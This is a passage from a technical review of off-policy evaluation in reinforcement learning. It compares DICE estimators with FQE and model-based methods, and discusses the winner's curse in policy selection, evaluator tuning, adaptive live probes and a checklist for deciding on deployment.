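The papers that introduced DualDICE and BestDICE reported accurate estimates on Cartpole, Reacher and small grids. Those experiments differ from the independent tests in several ways.

In the original experiments, the behaviour policy was usually a noisier version of the target policy. Fu and colleagues write that, in their experience, every method works better in this case. But distance between the policies can't fully explain the estimators' errors. DualDICE and GradientDICE still did poorly when Fujimoto and colleagues collected the HalfCheetah data with the target policy itself, which was deterministic.

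Task difficulty also explains only some of the failures. BestDICE failed to rank the policies even on cartpole swing-up, which has just five state variables and one action variable. Continuous actions are an even weaker explanation. DualDICE did well on Reacher, which has continuous actions, while both older DICE methods diverged on Atari, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves.

The original authors also searched for good learning rates. Fujimoto and colleagues kept their settings constant across the robot tasks, which is closer to the position of an analyst who has only logs. Fu and colleagues used the true values to tune the variational power method on Cartpole swing-up, but its rank correlation on that task was still only 0.01. BestDICE is a different ratio estimator, so tuning might have helped it more.

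Some of the contrast also comes from which methods were compared and how error was measured. The original papers mainly compared DICE with importance sampling and other ratio estimators. BestDICE still has a lower median error than importance sampling on both halves of DOPE (31 against 44, and 530 against 604). The methods that beat it are FQE and learned models. The original experiments also measured the error for one target policy at a time, so a problem with ranking policies would not have shown up.

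### Logs left by people

DOPE also includes four datasets of human decisions, in which people operated a simulated robot hand. The table gives the absolute errors.

| Task | BestDICE | FQE | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 1,108 | 389 | 870 |
| Hammer a nail | 5,677 | 6,000 | 7,352 |
| Twirl a pen | 4,193 | 2,872 | 3,926 |
| Move a ball | 4,526 | 593 | 638 |

Of the three methods, BestDICE has the lowest error on one task and the highest on the other three tasks, even though importance sampling relied on estimates of the operators' action probabilities. The datasets are small (roughly 5,000 to 11,000 transitions), so this is a hard test for any method.

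Testing outside a simulator is harder because someone has to deploy the target policy to learn its true value. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2021) provides real logs for evaluating one-step decisions. In this setting, the policy's actions don't affect later states, so the occupancy ratio reduces to an action ratio and the flow constraints aren't needed. The logs therefore can't be used to test whether a DICE estimator corrects the mix of states. In 2021, Fu and colleagues called for evaluation on real-world datasets, but the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described below still rely on simulators.

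### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on model-based evaluation treats DICE as an older baseline. Model-based methods train a model to predict the next state and reward, run the target policy in that model from sampled starting states, and average the discounted rewards. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) tests such a model on DOPE. It compares the model mainly with another learned model, the energy-based transition model of Chen and colleagues (2024), which it describes as the state of the art on that benchmark. The DICE method in the comparison is still BestDICE, from 2020.

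*STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce trajectories for the target policy. Its tests cover HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with ten target policies for each and trajectories of 768 steps. The comparison methods include FQE, importance sampling, a doubly robust method and two other generative or model-based evaluators, but only one estimator based on density ratios.

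The newest DICE papers mostly compare ratio estimators with each other. The D4RL test in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares four methods, all of which reweight logged rewards. The calibration experiments of van der Laan and Kallus are larger, with 960 comparisons on D4RL from samples of 10,000 and 50,000 transitions, but all four of their base estimators are also ratio estimators. The errors are on a different scale from DOPE's, so they can't be compared with its FQE scores.

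Biswas and colleagues included GenDICE and BestDICE in tests that extended to MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks with continuous actions. They ran both with the same learning rate for 100,000 updates and used the true values only to compute the final errors. Their discount factor was 0.9, so rewards more than 44 steps ahead had less than 1% of the weight of an immediate reward. With DOPE's discount factor of 0.995, the weight takes about 920 steps to fall that low, so the two sets of results concern very different horizons.

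There is less direct evidence on FQE-like methods. In the Average-DICE tests, a plain temporal-difference estimate beat most ratio estimators, including BestDICE. Che and colleagues note that SR-DICE also does worse than deep TD. FORE has beaten unweighted FQE only on the two small problems from its first tests.

On robot-control tasks, the evidence therefore favours FQE, or a good learned model, over DualDICE and BestDICE. It is unknown how the newer ratio estimators compare, because the published tests of FORE, Average-DICE and calibrated ratios don't include a modern world model, and those of FORE and calibrated ratios don't include FQE on robot tasks. The benchmarks needed for such a comparison are still in use. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) used Hopper and DOPE to test ways of choosing between fitted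 estimates.

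## When is an estimate good enough to decide on deployment?

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on what the analyst will do with it. An estimate can be good enough for choosing which policies to try out but useless for guaranteeing a minimum result.

### Three decisions

An analyst with dozens of candidate policies may only want to pick a few for a live trial. For that, the estimates only need to rank the policies correctly. Estimator A from the previous section does this, even though it overestimates every policy's value by 0.50.

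To decide whether a candidate policy beats the current one, we need the correct sign for the difference between their values. Errors shared by the two estimates cancel only if both come from the same estimator. Suppose the current policy in the two-state example switches to state 2 and stays there, earning 0.50 according to its own records. Replacing it with the policy that always switches would lose 0.17, but estimator A values that policy at 0.83, which suggests a gain of 0.33. Estimating both values from the same logs also reduces noise in the difference. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.032, compared with 0.071 for independent errors.

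Certifying that a policy meets a minimum value requires the estimate itself to be accurate. The lower end of the estimate's confidence interval has to be above the minimum, and the errors the interval leaves out have to be small.

Even a perfect value estimate reveals little about rare, severe failures, because the value is an average. Suppose one policy returns 0.50 in every run, and another returns 0.52 in 99% of runs and −1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, about 0.505, and there is a 13% chance that 200 of its runs include no failure. The occupancy ratio can also be used to estimate the discounted frequency of failures, by setting the reward to 1 for every failure and 0 for everything else. But this frequency can be the same whether many runs fail once or a few runs fail many times. It also takes about 3,000 independent runs of a policy without a failure to conclude,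 with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Suppose 20 policies all have a true value of 0.5, and their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate is then expected to be 0.5 + 1.87 · 0.05, or about 0.59, because choosing the highest favours policies whose errors happened to be positive. An ordinary 95% interval around that estimate contains 0.5 only about 60% of the time. With 100 policies, the expected highest estimate is 0.63.

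Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is milder when all the estimates come from the same logs, because part of the error then shifts them all together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected top score falls to 0.55.

How much the winner's curse matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, distinguishes the error in the winner's estimated value from the error in its estimated gain over the "champion" already in use. An analyst who only has to choose a policy doesn't need an accurate estimate of either, as long as the choice is right.

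The simplest remedy is to estimate the winner's value again on logs that weren't used to choose it. In the example, the new estimate would average 0.5. If there are no spare logs, the analyst can use lower confidence limits that hold for all 20 policies at once. A one-sided 95% limit then lies 2.81 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.64, so a winner estimated at 0.59 has a lower limit of 0.45.

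### When the same data trained the policy

Training a policy amounts to choosing among an enormous number of candidates. If the policy is evaluated on the same logs used to train it, the winner's curse can be far larger than in the example with 20 candidates. The usual solution is to train on one part of the data and evaluate on another.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting the data isn't enough if the evaluator uses a fitted model to fill in unobserved outcomes, because two models fitted on separate data can make the same mistake. Suppose a common treatment has an average reward of −0.2 and a rare one −0.5, and each half of the data has 1,000 records of the common treatment and 10 of the rare one. Flexible models usually have a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero. If the penalty has the same effect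 as adding 30 zero-reward records for each treatment, the estimates are about −0.19 and −0.13. A policy trained on one half will therefore choose the rare treatment. The evaluator's model, fitted on the other half, predicts a gain of 0.07 over the common treatment, when the true result is a loss of 0.3.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in an environment where no assignment could do better than a random one. Model-based evaluation still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had used this kind of evaluation to estimate gains of 22–75%, and several countries have used such algorithms to place thousands of refugees. One of the research teams has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model of the outcomes. All but two of the 55 relevant papers that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*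 relied on model-based evaluation.

They recommend weighting held-out records by known action probabilities instead. An analyst with logs of unknown origin doesn't have those probabilities, and using a fitted occupancy ratio doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier section, critics that don't depend on the action gave an estimate of 0.30, and they would give the same estimate on any large, separate sample.

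Some policies are also easier to evaluate than others. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training policies for both a high expected value and an improvement large enough, relative to its standard error, to detect on held-out data.

Splitting the data is risky when there is little of it, because the few trajectories with high rewards may all land on one side. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) prove in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* that relying on a single split can lead to choosing the wrong training algorithm with substantial probability. They split the data at random many times, choose the algorithm with the best average score, and retrain it on all the data. This is a good way to choose an algorithm, but it leaves no unused data for certifying the final policy.

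DICE estimators usually reuse data in another way, by fitting the ratio and averaging the rewards on the same records. Aslan, Bongers and Oliehoek, in *Mitigating double-dipping in behavior-agnostic RL*, call this "double dipping" and apply cross-fitting to BestDICE. On 20 datasets from the FrozenLake grid world, the mean squared error fell by 56% with two folds and 68% with five. Some of the gain may come from averaging several fitted ratios. Cross-fitting doesn't help if the policy was trained on the same logs.

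### BayesDICE: matching the choice to its purpose

Suppose an analyst can try two of three policies live. She believes that A is worth 0.52 and B 0.51, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that C is worth 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Ranking by the estimate or by a lower limit selects A and B. But if the errors are independent and normal, the better of A and C has an expected value of 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the better of A and B, because C might turn out to be much better than A.

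Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, therefore estimate a whole distribution of plausible values for each policy. Their method, BayesDICE, starts with a prior distribution p over occupancy ratios and finds the distribution q that minimises

KL(q‖p) + c · E_q[ ℓ(ζ) ]

Here ℓ(ζ) measures how badly ζ violates the flow constraints on the logs, and c sets how much these violations count. Each ratio drawn from q gives one plausible value, E_D[ζ·r]. A second algorithm then draws many sets of values, scores every possible ranking on each set, and keeps the ranking with the best average score. The analyst can choose any score, such as the chance that the best policy is among the top two. Trying every ranking is practical only for short lists, since ten candidates already have about 3.6 million rankings.

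In tests on a two-armed bandit and Reacher, scoring rankings by the actual goal worked better than ranking by the mean or by a confidence limit. Ranking by the lower limit was almost always worse than ranking by the mean, though certification still needs a lower limit. The method treats the policies' values as independent, although they come from the same logs, and its distributions can't reflect an error shared by every ratio drawn from q.

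### How much data does selection need?

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's value, because a method that always picks the better policy can also be used to work out values.

We can see why by adding a new first step where one action earns a known reward and ends the process, and the other continues with the target policy. If the target policy is worth 1/3, a reliable selector chooses a reward of 1/2 over the policy, the policy over a reward of 1/4, and a reward of 3/8 over the policy. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices narrow it to 1/128 of its original width.

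Selection is therefore as hard as evaluation in the worst case. With A actions, H steps and a tolerated loss of ε, it can take on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² logged episodes. For two actions, 20 steps and a loss of 0.1, that is about 52 million episodes. But selection is feasible whenever evaluation is, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. FQE achieves this if its function class is suitable and the logs cover every candidate. Selection can also be easier than evaluation, for example when all the candidates are equally good and any choice is right.

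Analysts can also choose the candidate whose Q-function has the smallest Bellman error. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues propose a version that can be tuned by ordinary regression on held-out data. But the logs must then also cover an optimal policy, and one candidate's Q-function must be nearly optimal. An optimal Q-function multiplied by 100 still gives the right actions, but its Bellman error is very high, so the method would reject it.

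In tests on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, neither FQE nor the Bellman-error method consistently beat picking a policy at random. The tests used one million logged transitions, half to train the candidate policies and half to choose between them.

### Who tunes the evaluator?

An evaluator has its own hyperparameters, such as network size and learning rate. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask: if evaluators tune the training of policies, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" Researchers often avoid this question. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they judge most methods for learning policies from logs by running the final policy in the environment, which an analyst with only logs can't do.

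A good score on held-out logs doesn't show that an estimate is good enough to decide on deployment either. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out that the target policy visits different states from those in the logs, so an evaluator can fit the held-out logs well and still get the policy's value wrong.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues choose among candidate Q-functions with a method called LSTD-Tournament. It gives candidate Q_i the loss

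max_k | E_D[ Q_k(s,a) · ( Q_i(s,a) − r − γQ_i(s′,a′) ) ] |

and picks the candidate with the smallest loss. Every candidate thus serves as a test function for all the others. Since the loss never squares a residual, it avoids the double-sampling problem.

Suppose the candidates in the two-state example are the true Q^π and a function that equals 1 everywhere, which would give a value of 1/2. The constant's residual is 0.5 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 2. These average to zero, so using the constant as the test function doesn't reveal its error. With Q^π as the test function, the weighted average is −0.25, so the method picks Q^π, whose loss is zero. But if all the candidates were constants, the method would pick a wrong function with a loss of zero. Its guarantee therefore assumes that Q^π is among the candidates.

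Under this assumption and a coverage condition, the number of records needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². For BVFT, the earlier method this one builds on, it grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data rather than four times as much.

To test LSTD-Tournament, Liu, Zhao and colleagues made 15 versions of the Hopper robot simulator with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of noise. They treated one version as the true environment, logged 3,200 transitions from it, and used each method to choose the version that best predicted the values of a set of target policies. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. Some other methods did better in particular cases but failed badly when the true environment changed. For example, choosing the simulator that best predicted the next state worked poorly when noise was high. All the methods became less accurate when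 the true environment was not among the candidates.

This method selects Q-functions, but a similar test works for ratios. As an earlier section showed, the error of the dual estimate equals L_0(Q^π, ζ), so an analyst can compute L_0 on held-out records with several fitted Q-functions as critics. If one of them is close to Q^π, the largest violation indicates how wrong the estimate could be. The calibration error of van der Laan and Kallus is also the largest violation over a set of critics, but those critics depend only on the fitted weight, so it doesn't require a separate critic class.

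The most direct check on an estimator is to test it on past policies whose values are already known. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) tunes its estimator on such policies and keeps the settings that rank them best. This check is less reliable if the old policies resemble the logs much more than the new one does.

### Adding live trials where the logs are thin

No evaluator can supply missing data. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) add a small number of live trials, which they call probes, and use a method called CAD to decide how the probes should act.

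Let α be the probes' share of the combined trajectories and x(s,a) the occupancy of the probe policy. CAD chooses x to minimise

Ψ = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a)² / [ (1−α) · d^D(s,a) + α · x(s,a) ]

Ψ is the second moment of the occupancy ratio on the combined data, so a smaller Ψ means a larger effective sample size. A probe can't jump directly to a rare state, so x must satisfy the state-level flow constraints, which leave the choice of actions free.

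The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so standard solvers can solve the problem easily. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for its state gives the probe policy.

The best probe can differ from the target policy. Suppose the target in the two-state example flips a coin at every step, and the logs lack (2, switch) but contain the other three pairs in equal shares. Let probes supply 10% of the combined data. If the probes follow the target policy, Ψ is 2.13 and the effective sample size is 47% of the records. The optimal probe always switches, because that reaches the missing pair most often. It lowers Ψ to 1.37 and raises the effective sample size to 73%.

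In practice the transition probabilities and d^π are unknown. CAD estimates them from the data collected so far, runs some of the probes, and repeats, usually for three rounds. It then weights each record by the estimated d^π divided by the sum of the combined frequency and a small number λ. For continuous states, it groups similar states into cells and simulates the target policy with neural networks.

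For a fixed probe policy and sufficiently accurate occupancy estimates, Li and colleagues bound the mean squared error by C·Ψ/n, where n is the number of trajectories and C doesn't depend on the probe policy. This is why they minimise Ψ. The bound for the full, adaptive procedure adds terms for errors in the estimated occupancies, bias from λ, and large weights. The terms for large weights include 96ℓ²/(n²λ²), where ℓ is a logarithmic factor above 1. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and 700 trajectories, the largest number in their grid-world test, this term alone exceeds 100 million, so the bound can't be used as an error range.

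The table shows root mean squared errors. In the columns for probes, the estimates use the logs and the probes together.

| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Random probes | Target policy as probe | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 10 | 10.99 | 11.74 | 10.61 | 7.96 |
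| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 10.99 | 13.59 | 7.45 | 4.87 |
| Waymo driving | 1,000 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Waymo driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Waymo driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

CAD helps most when there are few probes. In Gridworld, where the true value is 3.02, five probes reduce the error from 2.97 to 0.29. With many probes, running the target policy is about as good, and was slightly better in one of the seven Waymo settings. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the true value is about 14, so an error of 4.87 is still large. The Waymo test used recorded human driving as its logs, but the probes ran in a simulator. The comparisons also leave out the simplest alternative, running the target policy and averaging its returns without using the logs.

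Probes are meant to collect data where little exists, and the design problem doesn't include the harm they might do. A limit on their expected harm would be linear in x and so keep the problem convex, but the analyst would have to know how harmful probes are in the same places where data are scarce. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for measuring unusually bad outcomes to future work.

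### Checks before deployment

The experiments with DICE estimators described so far measured accuracy and were not used to decide whether to deploy a policy, so they provide no tested thresholds. The analyst can compare each quantity with a margin, the smallest difference in value that would change the decision. For example, with a margin of 0.05 and rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, a one-sided 95% limit needs an effective sample size of roughly 270. The checks are listed in order because failing an early check makes the later numbers meaningless.

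| Step | What to measure | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden information | The share of logged decisions whose inputs are all on record | Record the missing inputs, randomise some decisions, or report a range for a plausible Γ |
| 2. Stability | The change in rewards and transitions between early and late records of the same pairs | Use only recent logs, or collect new ones |
| 3. Missing pairs | The covered mass | Report bounds, add probes, or change the policy so that it avoids the gap |
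| 4. Thin coverage | The effective sample size, compared with the number the margin requires | Collect more logs or add probes |
| 5. Quality of the ratio | The largest flow violation on held-out records, with several fitted Q-functions as critics | Retrain, calibrate or use a different function class |
| 6. Quality of the evaluator | Its error on past policies with known values | Retune it, then test it on past policies not used for tuning |
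| 7. Agreement | The gap between the ratio estimate, FQE and a learned model | If the gap exceeds the margin, treat the value as unknown |
| 8. The decision itself | On untouched logs, the lower limit of the value or of the gain over the current policy | Keep the current policy, or use the estimate only to choose candidates for a trial |
| 9. Severe failures | The number of failures in runs of the new policy, and the upper limit on their rate | Extend a supervised trial, or add a safeguard that overrides the policy |
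| 10. Limited release | The average reward in live use, compared with the predicted interval | Return to the old policy and use the new records to find the error |
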